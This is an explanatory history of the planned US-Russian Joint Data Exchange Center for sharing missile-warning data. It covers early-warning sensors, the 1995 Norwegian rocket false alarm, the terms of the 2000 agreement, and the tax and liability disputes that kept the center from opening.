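# The US-Russian Joint Data Exchange Center, a missile-warning agreement that was never carried out

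## What danger was a shared warning center meant to reduce?

The Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) was a planned office in Moscow where American and Russian officers would have shown each other the missile launches that their countries' warning systems had detected. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced the idea in September 1998, and Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a detailed memorandum on 4 June 2000. The center never operated. The Russian arms-control specialist Leonid Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, wrote that the two countries had come very close to opening it and that most experts still thought it a useful idea.

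The center was meant to reduce the risk that a government would mistake a harmless event for a nuclear attack and fire its own missiles in response. The mistake would begin with a false alarm, a warning of attack when none is under way, in a state's early-warning system. This system consists of the satellites, radars and command posts that the state uses to detect missile launches and judge whether it is under attack.

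### Detecting a launch

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts. While the engines burn, the exhaust gives off intense infrared radiation, which satellites can detect almost at once. Ground radars detect the missile or its warheads later, after these rise above the horizon, but they measure the path more accurately and so give a better estimate of the size of an attack (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*).

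Sunlight reflected from clouds is the main source of interference for warning satellites, because it appears in the same infrared bands they use to detect missiles. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how the Soviet Union designed its Oko satellites to deal with this. They passed high over northern Europe and viewed American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a rising missile stood out against black space. This delayed detection by roughly a minute, because from the side the thick lower atmosphere hides a missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 or 30 to 40 kilometers, depending on which infrared wavelength the designers chose. American satellites look down on almost the whole surface of the Earth and scan it every ten seconds.

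Both countries want satellites and radars to confirm a warning before they believe it, since something that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor will seldom cause one in the other. In 1983 reflected sunlight nearly caused a serious false alarm in the Oko satellite system, which Podvig traces to software that could not handle the reflections. Radar would not have detected them. An independent check also helps when neither sensor is at fault. On 9 November 1979 someone at the American command center in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet strike, and missile crews prepared to launch. The alarm ended when American leaders checked the raw satellite data and found no launches.

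Much of the Russian process is automated. According to Ryabikhin, the designers first planned a visual channel so an operator could help judge the satellite picture, but later dropped it. They argued that highly qualified specialists had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be swayed by emotion. The system now moves from one threat level to the next automatically. An operator reports that a warning has gone out and can argue for blocking it as an error.

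All this has to happen within the half hour or so that a land-based missile takes to fly between the two countries. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calculated that the United States would usually have 20 to 25 minutes left once both kinds of sensor had confirmed an attack. Russia might not detect an attack until 20 minutes before impact, and might not confirm it until 15 to 17 minutes before, or as few as 10. Russia has less time mostly because its radars are closer to the targets they protect and because American submarines can fire from nearby waters, with flight times of 15 minutes or less.

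The minutes matter because of launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear missiles after an attack is detected but before its warheads land. It appeals to planners whose missiles sit in fixed silos, where a first strike could destroy them, and it is supposed to deter such a strike by making retaliation certain. It also forces leaders to act on sensor data before any explosion has confirmed an attack. Podvig points out that a false warning is harder to guard against than an unauthorized launch attempt. Engineers can anticipate an intruder and build locks, but during a false alarm everyone follows the same procedure as in a real attack. American policy has been to keep the option while denying that the country relies on it. When Podvig wrote, Russia had never disclosed how far it relied on launch on warning.

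### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

The best-known test of this system after the Cold War came on 25 January 1995, when NASA and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, an island off northwestern Norway, to study the northern lights. EUCOM, the US military's European Command, gives its peak altitude as 1,453 kilometers. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in northwestern Russia detected the rocket, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022).

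Andøya had launched hundreds of rockets, but this one resembled a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. Forden and colleagues reconstructed the resemblance stage by stage. The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third burned out below the radar horizon, then rose into view, trailing the rocket at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage, still burning, matched a Trident's second in speed and altitude, and the nosecone came off at about the same point as a Trident's would. Although the rocket was flying away from Russia, it crossed the path that missiles from the main American silo fields would take to Moscow, and a warhead exploding high on that path could have blinded Russian radars ahead of a larger attack.

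A Norwegian officer told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that on 14 December his country had notified Russia, the United States and others of the launch. The usual story is that the letter got lost in the Russian bureaucracy. Podvig's blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2005), suggests another possibility, that officials registered the letter properly but nobody noticed that this rocket would be much bigger than any previously fired from Andøya. It is still unknown which happened. In January 1999 a Russian spokesman reported another Norwegian research launch as a routine detection, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time* (1999).

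Accounts differ most on how far up the alarm went. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "black suitcase", the portable terminal for authorizing a nuclear strike, for the first time, and had followed the rocket's flight with his defense minister and generals. Western writers drew on this statement, and one former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares such accounts with Russian ones, which are mostly calmer. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert activated the suitcase but reportedly never reached the launch crews. A Moscow newspaper suspected at the time that Yeltsin was reminding the West of his arsenal while his army struggled in Chechnya.

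Podvig's view seems to have changed. In a 2000 article, he, Forden and Postol treated Yeltsin's direct involvement as the one known fact about the Russian response. By 2020 he was telling Russia Matters that the alarm very probably stopped at the early-warning command center and that aides may have staged the briefcase scene a day later. He rated the danger 3 out of 10, saying that Russian forces would not launch anything in response to a single missile and that their standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil.

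So the incident is poor evidence that the world nearly ended in 1995, but better evidence of how a false alarm gets resolved. Russia had a full set of Oko satellites watching the American silo fields at the time, and Forden and colleagues infer that the satellites showed no launches, which made a coordinated attack implausible. Russia had no similar reassurance about American submarines, which may be why its leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

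### Russia's blind spots

Within a few years Russia had lost much of that reassurance. A complete Oko constellation had nine satellites, spaced so that each in turn came into position over northern Europe. In February 1999 only three worked, according to Podvig, who is quoted in *Discussion on the Current Status of Russian Early Warning System*. These three left two gaps in coverage every day, one of nearly six hours and one of about an hour. That fits the US Congressional Budget Office's estimate, cited by Forden and colleagues, of at most 17 hours' coverage a day. A newer series of satellites, intended to watch the oceans for missiles launched from submarines, was not yet working.

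The radar network also had gaps, because the Soviet Union had built much of it in republics that were now independent. Under an agreement with Latvia, Russia shut down the station at Skrunda, which covered the North Atlantic, on 31 August 1998. A missile-defense radar near Moscow covered part of the gap but gave less warning. There was also an older gap facing the Pacific. Podvig thought it tolerable because the only American missiles that could exploit it were Trident I's, which were too weak to destroy Russian silos. But the US Navy was about to rearm four of its Pacific submarines with the larger and more accurate Trident II. Forden and colleagues concluded that a strike through this gap could destroy Moscow without warning.

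Steinbruner argues in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* that two countries that keep thousands of warheads ready to fire within minutes must each trust the other not to react to a false alarm. The United States could offer that assurance because its sensors would almost certainly detect a large attack, and so could also establish that none was under way. Russia's inability to offer the same assurance worried Washington because a mistaken Russian launch would hit American cities.

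Some doubted that the decay of the Russian system had made such a mistake more likely. Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, told reporters in September 1998 that the danger was already very low. Podvig argued that the Soviet Union had never had complete coverage and did not count on launching on warning in peacetime, because it expected an attack only in a crisis, when it would have time to disperse its forces. In his view, the decline may even have made a mistake less likely, since officers who distrust their equipment are slower to believe its warnings, and Americans might believe a false alarm because their system is so good.

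This argument is persuasive for an ordinary day but less so for a confrontation. Podvig grants that Russia seems to have the option of launching on warning in a crisis, and Steinbruner also places the real danger in a crisis. A Russian leader who already expected an attack, and whose satellites were in one of their blind periods, would have had little means of ruling it out. The problem also continued after the 1990s. Post titles in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* describe the space segment as "not in good shape" in December 2025 and, a few days later, say the satellites "may not be dead yet".

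### What already existed, and what was new in 1998

The center was what diplomats call a confidence-building measure, a step such as notification, data exchange or observation that lowers the risk of war by misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Washington and Moscow already had several such measures. The oldest was the 1963 hotline, a direct link reserved for heads of government.

The 1971 accidents agreement came next. Its terms, in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, require each side to announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its territory toward the other. Each must also notify the other at once if its warning system detects unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. This second duty is close to the center's purpose, but the two governments carried it out only case by case,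 according to the Arms Control Association's *Moscow Summit Brings Two Minor Arms Control Agreements*.

In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, to pass notifications over a dedicated link. The centers opened in April 1988. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* notes that they were never intended to manage crises. Staff test the link with human contact every two hours, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023). The launch-notification agreement of May 1988 gave the centers regular notifications to send. It requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement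 on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) argues that advance notice remains one of the most important tools for reducing risk.

But an advance notice states only what the sender itself intends to launch. It gives the recipient no information about a third country's missile, or about whether the object on the radar screen is the one in the notice. The Norwegian case showed how easily a notice can fail to reach the people at the screens, or fail to register with them. The 1998 proposal added a continuous exchange of what each side's sensors had detected. A Russian officer looking at an ambiguous radar track could then have learned within minutes what the American satellites had picked up. The Norwegian rocket was one of several motives for the proposal. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Early Warning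 System Agreement*, from June 2000, an official said the two sides had been discussing such ideas since the early 1990s.

In the short *Joint Statement on the Exchange of Information on Missile Launches and Early Warning*, Clinton and Yeltsin (1998) set the objective of a "continuous exchange" of information from their countries' warning systems on launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. They mentioned only the "possible establishment" of a jointly operated center. They also agreed to examine a scheme under which any country could announce its launches in advance, and told their experts to draw up a plan. Russia was to settle "necessary issues" arising from its international obligations on warning data, probably a reference to the former Soviet republics that still hosted its radars.

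Robert Bell, a special assistant to Clinton, gave some details of the plan the day before the signing, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Robert Bell* (1998). Data would flow both ways in nearly real time, come from satellites and radars, and cover launches worldwide. He said North Korea's test of a Taepo Dong-1 missile on 31 August was the kind of event the United States would have reported. Each country would process its data at home before sharing it, so the other would receive conclusions, such as the time and place of a launch, but not the sensor readings.

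The two sides had yet to settle the scope and detail of the data, how to send it, and whether to have a joint center at all. At his press conference with Clinton on 2 September, Yeltsin went further than the text and announced that there would be a center on Russian territory. A reporter had asked Bell more than once whether either side could withhold data on a particular launch. Bell would not speculate, and Warner said only that this was "not the general direction". Bell hoped to have a detailed plan within a few months and a working exchange in a year or two, certainly before Clinton left office.

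## What would the center have shared, and would it have been enough?

By June 2000 the negotiators had settled most of what the 1998 statement left open. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), the text Clinton and Putin signed, even gives the center's street address and the number of kitchen staff. The center was to start work 365 days after the signing and test its equipment and procedures for up to 100 days before the regular exchange began. The two governments would split the cost equally, and the agreement would last ten years, with five-year extensions if both wanted them. *U.S.-Russia Missile Accords to Strengthen Strategic Stability* (Ellis, 2000) reports a Pentagon official's figure of $7 million for the site, an old school, and its renovation.

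### From satellite to screen

Suppose the US Air Force test-fires a missile from California. American satellites detect the exhaust, and the American warning center uses the sensor readings to work out when and where the missile took off, what type it is and which way it is heading. Under the 2000 memorandum, the United States would have sent only this processed data to Moscow, and the sender was not to reveal whether a report came from a satellite or a radar.

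The sender had to provide the report in "a time frame that is near real time, if possible". An official said at the White House briefing on the day of the signing that this meant a minute or less. A report that fast would have been useful even in the few minutes Russia might have left after confirming an attack. But the memorandum does not give that figure, and the words "if possible" left the sender without a firm deadline.

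In Moscow the report would have appeared on an American display, both on a map and as figures. If Russian sensors had also picked up the missile, the Russian report would have appeared on a separate display beside it. Officers from both countries could have read both screens, but there was to be no merged picture. A report on a ballistic missile had up to seven items:

| Item | Precision |
| --- | --- |
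| Launch time | Hour and minute |
| Launch location | Latitude and longitude to one minute of arc (less than two kilometers) |
| Missile type | Intercontinental (ICBM), submarine-launched (SLBM), intermediate-range, medium-range or short-range ballistic missile, space launch vehicle, or other |
| Launch azimuth (compass heading) | Whole degrees |
| Impact area | Left to the Joint Commission |
| Impact time, if known | Hour and minute |
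| Number | "Single" or "multiple" |

Reports on space launches would have left out the impact area and time. For both missile and space launches, each side would have had to share launch information only "whenever available".

Two Americans and two Russians would have worked each shift, with six crews from each country taking turns around the clock. Most would have been lieutenants and captains, with direct lines to more senior watch officers. The full staff would have been 16 Americans and 81 Russians, but 62 of the Russians would have handled security and upkeep, 50 of them as guards. Each country would have appointed one of the center's two heads, who would have had equal authority.

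A reporter at the briefing asked why the two countries needed a joint center when they could send each other the data. The official answered that a worried officer could turn to a counterpart he worked with every day, who had a secure line to his own headquarters, and the two could resolve the matter within minutes. Officers from both countries had already tried out the displays and procedures at a temporary center in Colorado over New Year 2000.

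The negotiators had not yet written a procedure for officers at the center to discuss a possible false alarm. The memorandum lists the "efficient resolution of possible ambiguous situations" as one of the center's three tasks, but leaves the method to the Joint Commission, the US-Russian body that was to oversee the center. This was a serious omission, because the most useful message in a false alarm is that other sensors have detected no launches. American leaders ended the 1979 alarm by establishing that their satellites showed none. The memorandum's report formats cover only launches that a sensor has detected, and it has no format for reporting that there are none. A Russian officer whose own system showed an attack would have seen a blank American screen, and would then have had to ask the American beside it whether that meant no launches had been detected.

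### Which launches each side had to report

The exchange was to grow in three phases, and the Joint Commission would have decided when to move from one to the next. In Phase I, each country would have reported every ICBM or SLBM launch by either country that it detected, along with their space launches, "with rare exceptions". Phase II would have added the two countries' other ballistic missiles that flew farther than 1,500 kilometers or higher than 500 kilometers.

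Phase III would have extended the exchange to other countries' missiles with a range or peak altitude above 500 kilometers, but only if their path would cross American or Russian territory or their payload would land there. A similar test would have applied to other countries' space launches. Each side would also have had to report any foreign launch that it believed could confuse the other's warning system. Officials hoped to begin in the fall of 2001 and to complete the phases within months.

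This was less than Robert Bell had described in 1998, when he spoke of launches worldwide. The official at the White House briefing in 2000 confirmed that the United States would not have to mention an Israeli missile that was not flying toward Russia. Reporters asked why anyone would throw away such information. The official replied that the center was meant to prevent false warnings of attack, and that the filtering did not interfere with that. The memorandum left worldwide sharing for later discussion.

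### The 1995 rocket under these rules

Reporters also asked whether the agreement would cover a repeat of the Norwegian launch, and the official said it would. Under the memorandum, this is less certain, because coverage depends on the phase and on whose rocket it was.

Phase I would not have required a report. The memorandum defines ICBMs and SLBMs as vehicles for delivering weapons, and the Black Brant carried scientific instruments. Nor was it a space launch vehicle in the usual sense, since it put nothing into orbit. (The definition also includes rockets that deliver an object into "outer space", which a determined lawyer might stretch to a research rocket, but even then Phase I would have covered it only if it was American.)

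Phase II would have required a report if the rocket counted as American. The rocket met the broad definition of a ballistic missile, which covers anything that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight, "regardless of whether or not it is a weapon-delivery vehicle", and its peak of 1,453 kilometers was nearly three times the threshold. Its ownership is less clear. A rocket belonged to a country if that country's government, or any company or person under its laws, owned, possessed or controlled it. NASA had taken part in the launch, and *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal* (Bleek, 2001) calls the rocket "U.S.-Norwegian". The United States could have counted it as American, but it could also have pointed out that the launch took place in Norway with Norwegian scientists.

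If the rocket counted as Norwegian, any duty to report it would have had to come from Phase III. The rocket easily passed the altitude test but probably failed the territorial one, because it was flying away from Russia. The only other basis for reporting it was the clause on confusing launches, which applied only if American officers believed that the Russians might misread what they saw. One reporter asked why anyone would have flagged the 1995 launch, since the West had thought it completely harmless. The official said that the negotiators had "specifically tried to capture that kind of an incident" and that launches close to Russia's borders would generally qualify. Warning officers would get guidelines on this, but none existed yet.

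Either side could also have volunteered a report in any phase, and in this case one would have helped a great deal. The Russians were worried about a missile from an American submarine. An American report would have located the launch to within two kilometers, on the island of Andøya, and shown a single rocket heading away from Russia. That would probably have been enough in the fairly relaxed atmosphere of January 1995, even though the Russians would have been trusting the country they suspected of attacking them.

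On 16 December 2000 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov signed a second agreement, a memorandum on giving notice before launches. A Pentagon official told Arms Control Today that the 1995 incident was one of the main reasons for it. According to Bleek, it obliged the two countries to announce any ballistic missile launch with a range or a maximum altitude above 500 kilometers. (Pacific Forum says a launch had to exceed both limits, which would exempt a rocket that goes high but not far.) Space launches were to follow the same rule, with exceptions for reasons such as national security. Notices about satellites forced out of orbit, and about experiments that might disturb warning radars, were voluntary.

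According to Pacific Forum, a country would announce a launch between 24 hours and 30 days before its launch window opened. The window could last up to four days, and the country would report the launch itself within 48 hours. Officers could not identify an object on a radar screen from a notice this loose, but they could learn what to expect that week. According to the White House's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Warning Center* (2000), the center was also to store the notices. They would have been in the same room as the warning displays, so a notice like Norway's in 1995 would have been harder to overlook.

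The arrangement still had two large gaps. Norway was not a party, although Albright said other countries would be invited to join, according to the Washington File's *Albright, Ivanov on Pre-Launch Notification Agreement* (2000). Governments could also, understandably, leave out combat launches, so the notices would have been least complete during a war, when a misreading was most likely.

### How precise the reports would have been

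Steinbruner thought the figures in the center's reports were far too crude. American commanders worked with much more exact launch times, positions and headings, and he argued that an impact point calculated from the center's figures would be of no operational use.

The heading alone shows how large the error could be. If the sender rounds it to the nearest whole degree, the true heading may lie up to half a degree to either side. On a flat map, two lines that start at the same point and differ by one degree are about 175 kilometers apart after 10,000 kilometers. On a globe they spread more slowly and are farthest apart a quarter of the way around, which happens to be at about 10,000 kilometers. With an Earth radius of 6,371 kilometers, the sideways distance there is

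6,371 km × sin(90°) × π/180 ≈ 111 km.

Rounding alone could therefore introduce an error of half a degree, or about 56 kilometers. The recipient could still have told a missile flying toward Moscow from one flying into the Pacific, but not whether the target was a city or a command post 50 kilometers outside it. A missile's heading and launch point also do not reveal how far it will fly, so the recipient would have had to trust the sender's estimate of the impact area. The negotiators had not agreed on a format for that estimate.

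"Multiple" could have meant two missiles or two hundred. Steinbruner thought commanders would most need to know an attack's size and targets.

Most of this precision is unnecessary for dispelling a false alarm, though. When sunlight on clouds triggers a warning, as it did in the Soviet satellite system in 1983, there is no missile and so no target to calculate. A rough report would be enough to tell the recipient that the other side has detected nothing.

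Steinbruner also complained that the reports would have carried no margins of error, and this complaint is harder to answer. A Russian radar might give an object's heading as 352 degrees while the American report gave 355. If both figures came with margins, an officer could judge whether they described the same object. Without them, he might conclude that there were two missiles or that the Americans were hiding something.

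### Calm times and crises

Steinbruner expected the center to be modestly helpful in ordinary times but worried about how it would work in a confrontation. Russian nuclear forces were so vulnerable to a first strike, even by conventional aircraft, that Russia depended on retaliating quickly. If the United States began air operations in or near Russia, Russian officers would have had to decide within minutes whether to believe reports that American officials had filtered. He thought that even tensions as mild as those over Kosovo in 1999 would sharply raise the danger of a false alarm. Restrictions that nobody minded in peacetime could then cause suspicion, and the center might fail just when both sides had come to rely on it. He wrote that no regulator would license a nuclear reactor with such an obvious way of failing.

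A country could also stop sharing its data. It had to give six months' notice to leave the agreement, but it could have cited the phrases "if possible" and "whenever available" to justify a shorter interruption. The other country could have complained to the Joint Commission, which had 30 days to reach a decision before passing the dispute to the two governments. Steinbruner argued that the exchange would fully reassure both countries only if they were sure that neither could suddenly end it to gain a military advantage.

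In October 2026, Ukraine's president said that early warnings of Russian missile attacks had resumed after talks with American officials (Associated Press, *Zelenskyy says early warning system for Russian missile attacks resumes*, 2026). US Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that Washington had suspended intelligence sharing (AFP, *Rubio says no pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine*, 2026). He pointed to a software problem in Ukraine's warning system (Katola, *Kyiv gets no warning of the first of two Russian ballistic waves*, 2026).

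A technical fault and a deliberate cutoff may look the same at first to the side receiving the data. If the screen showing American data had gone blank during a crisis, Russian officers might have taken it as a sign that an attack was coming, in which case they would have been better off without the screen.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this argument. Steinbruner himself says nobody can measure how much filtering turns reassurance into suspicion. Russia would also have kept its own satellites and radars, and could have gone back to relying on them if it stopped trusting the American reports. The danger seems greatest if Moscow had let its own system decay further because the center appeared to make up for the decay.

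American officials promised little. Ellis reports that one of them told reporters that sharing information could not solve the problem of accidental nuclear war, but that both countries ought to have decent early warning. The two governments worried less about deliberate attacks than about misread events, for which a limited exchange looked adequate. Washington planned to start small and add detail as each stage worked. According to Steinbruner, the Americans sincerely regarded even the first stage as a major gesture, since Russia would have received essentially the same data that the United States had long given its allies.

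Pacific Forum's history of launch notifications gives this caution some support. It finds that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have lasted, while broad and intrusive ones have often failed. But it counts the center among the failures, so even the American version may have been too ambitious.

Some Russian specialists wanted to begin instead with very detailed data about one region of common concern, such as Iran, and to include more countries. They seem to have thought Washington would be more open about Iranian missiles than about the routes its own missiles would take. But Steinbruner points out that American sensors work much the same everywhere, so precise data on Iran would also have revealed how well the United States could track Russian missiles. He thought the United States should accept some loss of secrecy and eventually share sensor output and the algorithms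 for interpreting it, which would have made it much harder for either country to launch a surprise attack on the other. He saw this as a bigger concession for the United States than for Russia, but well worth making.

### Better sensors instead of shared reports

Another option was to make Russia less dependent on American reports. Steinbruner cites Geoffrey Forden, who had helped reconstruct the 1995 incident, as arguing that aid to Russia's own warning system should come first. People who took this position doubted that the two countries could or should ever exchange enough data. Their approach has a clear advantage in a crisis, because a Russian satellite would keep working whatever Washington decided, and Russian officers could examine its readings themselves. But it would not have given them an American colleague to question when the readings made no sense.

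Steinbruner favored direct aid too, but expected more from a joint project called RAMOS, short for Russian-American observation satellite. The two countries would have built and operated a pair of satellites that watched the same missile in infrared from widely separated angles. One satellite can establish only a bright object's direction, but a second line of sight gives its position in three dimensions, and a series of positions gives its speed and course. As soon as the missile's engines stopped, the operators could then have estimated where a warhead would land. The second view might also have helped identify reflected sunlight by showing that a bright spot was no higher than the clouds. In mid-2001 RAMOS was still a proposal, and neither government had connected it to the center.

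## Why was the center never opened?

The project had weak backing from the start. Steinbruner writes that the two governments did little internal preparation before the September 1998 summit and held only cursory negotiations. Clinton was facing impeachment and Yeltsin was in failing health, so neither could easily push a reluctant bureaucracy. Technical details slowed the follow-up talks, according to the Clinton Library. The talks stopped in spring 1999 because Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia during the Kosovo crisis.

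### The trial run in Colorado

Worry about the year 2000 brought the two sides back together. Many computers stored years as two digits, and nobody could be certain how older warning systems would behave when 99 became 00. The Pentagon did not expect an accidental launch, but it trusted Russia's computers less than its own. The United States proposed a temporary center because a permanent one could not be ready in time.

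US Defense Secretary William Cohen and Russian Defense Minister Igor Sergeyev signed the agreement in Moscow on 13 September 1999. At the ceremony, Sergeyev complained that differences over Kosovo had thrown relations "way back" (Kozaryn, 1999, *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*). The temporary center still opened little more than three months later. From 21 December to 16 January, 18 Russian officers worked beside Americans at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, near but outside the main US warning center in Cheyenne Mountain. The Americans supplied missile-warning data and reports of other events that might cause alarm, such as airspace violations. There were no major problems, and by Steinbruner's account both sides found the experience very congenial.

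### The June 2000 agreement and its missing parts

When Clinton and Putin met in June 2000, their governments were in a new dispute over missile defense. A US law of July 1999 committed the country to deploying a national missile defense as soon as the technology allowed, but the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty prohibited such a system. Russia would not accept the treaty changes that Washington wanted. Steinbruner thinks the two presidents returned to the idea of a warning center partly to work around this impasse. If so, the dispute helped produce the agreement and later delayed it.

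The plan was modest. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* reported that the two countries would model the center on the one in Colorado and finish the $7 million renovation by June 2001. "We've done this once," said a spokesman for the North American air defense command. In September 2000, the White House's *U.S.-Russian Strategic Stability Cooperation Initiative* still gave June 2001 as the starting date, with full operations by September 2001. The December 2000 agreement on advance launch notices had a one-year deadline, which Bleek says the negotiators chose to match the center's opening.

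The 2000 memorandum postponed two issues that the governments had to settle before the center could open. Article 9 left taxes and customs duties to be settled only "once the JDEC architecture has been defined". Article 15 left the Joint Commission to work out agreements on liability, meaning who would pay if the project caused damage, and allowed design work but no construction until those agreements were in force.

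These clauses undercut the timetable. Under the memorandum, the parties only "intend" to meet the 365-day timetable, while Article 15 was an outright ban. The Joint Commission could decide only by agreement, so either government could stop construction by not agreeing. Referring the dispute to the governments would not have broken the deadlock, because they had no deadline and no default rule for settling it. The White House's *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Funding Procedures* (2000), a companion text, also made every payment depend on available funds and, where the law required it, on approval by Congress or the Russian government.

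The tax question mattered because taxes could upset the equal split of costs. Suppose each country paid $3.5 million of the $7 million, and Russia taxed the whole American share at a hypothetical rate of 20 percent. The United States would pay $4.2 million in total. Russia would collect $0.7 million in tax, reducing its net cost to $2.8 million. American officials could fairly say that this was not equal sharing, though neither sum is large for a defense ministry.

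George W. Bush took office in January 2001, and his administration put the project under review along with much else from the Clinton administration. The center was due to open by that June, when Bush and Putin first met, in Slovenia. Steinbruner found no sign that they tried to settle the details holding it up. The building in Moscow stood abandoned on an overgrown lot, where local teenagers reportedly went to drink.

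Later that year Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official working on the project, told a seminar at the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction. "It essentially boils down to diplomatic issues," he said, according to a 2001 story on the Fox News website (2015). He thought testing could start at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled these issues within two months, but they did not. In Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*, Admiral James Ellis blamed cost-sharing and liability for the delay.

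### Attempts at revival, 2006 to 2010

The best chance to open the center came after autumn 2006, when the two countries settled a similar liability dispute over the disposal of weapons plutonium, a much more contentious project. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* quotes an American official in April 2007 who hoped to reuse that settlement and called the center's remaining problems "relatively minor". That same month, two Russian officials told the association's magazine that the center's fate now depended on an American plan to put ten missile interceptors in Poland. If the United States went ahead, they said, Russia would not want to risk revealing technical details of its warning system. American officials were surprised that the Russians had linked the center to the interceptors.

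Talks continued anyway. The United States invited a Russian delegation for late June 2007, but two weeks beforehand the Russian government had not yet formed a position, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *JDEC Invitation Delivered to Russian Foreign Ministry* (2007). That year Russia also offered to share data from its radars at Gabala in Azerbaijan and Armavir in southern Russia, so that both countries could follow Iranian missile tests. President Dmitry Medvedev repeated the offer in 2008, according to an American official's speech reported in Collina's *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (2010).

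Lawyers from both sides met in Moscow on 25 June 2008. A leaked cable, the U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), records their arguments. John Arbogast, who led the American side, wanted to adapt the plutonium settlement. Alexander Bavykin, his Russian counterpart, answered that its terms suited nuclear work and that the center would contain no nuclear material. The Americans suggested that damage could come from a drunken visitor destroying the computers, an accident in the parking lot, or a design flaw that made a terrorist attack on the center more harmful to the neighborhood.

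By the end of the day the Russians had provisionally accepted that neither government would sue the other, and had agreed to a qualified waiver of claims against American officials. The remaining liability dispute was over American contractors, whom Washington also wanted to protect. Bavykin wanted them to take out insurance and be subject to Russian law. He said his ministry could not justify immunity for private firms to the Duma, the lower house of parliament. The 2000 memorandum had taken effect on signature, but the liability question could apparently still involve the legislature.

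The two sides hardly discussed taxes. Bavykin had not looked closely at the American proposal, and a Russian colonel pointed out that taxes were a matter for the Finance Ministry, which had sent nobody.

The two governments were also looking for a building again. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-Russia JDEC Experts Meetings* (2008), a cable from July, proposes a meeting on 5 August about the security of the building "that will be selected." There, the Americans would answer a question that the Russian defense ministry had sent them the previous September. Talks on taxes were to follow a day or two later, in the same week that Russia went to war with Georgia.

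Bush's successor, Barack Obama, tried again. On 6 July 2009, he and Medvedev announced in the White House's *Joint Statement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2009) that their experts were "intensifying dialogue" on the center. They wanted it to become the basis for an international system of launch notices. Collina observes that officials had first promoted the center as a way to support Russia's weak warning system, but by then saw it as a step toward cooperation on missile defense.

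The memorandum most likely lapsed when its ten-year term ended on 4 June 2010, without either government drawing attention to it. There is no sign that they agreed to extend it. In another statement on 24 June, Obama and Medvedev referred to efforts to establish "a mechanism" for exchanging warning data and said that experts would meet soon "to begin this process". That would be an odd way to describe a ten-year-old agreement that was still in force. Collina, writing the next month, called the center unrealized and mentioned no extension.

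### Missile-defense talks and the break of 2014

Some of the center's functions continued to appear for a few years in proposals for missile-defense cooperation. The Moscow Times (2012) described one option, a permanent link from the Gabala and Armavir radars to a joint US-Russian center on missile threats. Poland, Norway and Turkey planned to share radar data with Russia, and Dmitry Rogozin, Russia's envoy to NATO, promised a similar Russian center in return. The analyst Pavel Felgenhauer, quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Poland, Norway and Turkey to Share Early Warning Radar Data with Russia*, thought such exchanges were technically feasible but depended on the general state of East-West relations.

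Washington was also considering whether to give Moscow secret data about its interceptors, possibly including their speed when the engines burn out, according to The Moscow Times' *Secret Data Offered for Missile Shield Approval*. That figure would help Russian engineers judge whether the interceptors could catch Russian missiles. It has little to do with false alarms like the one in 1995, which the discussion had originally been about.

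After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO suspended practical cooperation with Moscow. In 2019 Ryabikhin listed the lack of contact between the American and Russian militaries among the factors that made an accidental conflict more likely.

### Which explanation fits?

Taxes and liability are the standard explanation, and the only one the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives. It is legally correct, because construction could not start without a liability agreement. It doesn't explain as well why the problem lasted so long, since the sums were small and lawyers settled much of the liability question in one day in 2008. The problem lasted partly because American officials feared setting a precedent. The same dispute affected other American projects in Russia, so a concession on the center might have proved expensive elsewhere. That concern should have mattered much less after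 the plutonium settlement, yet four more years of talks produced no center.

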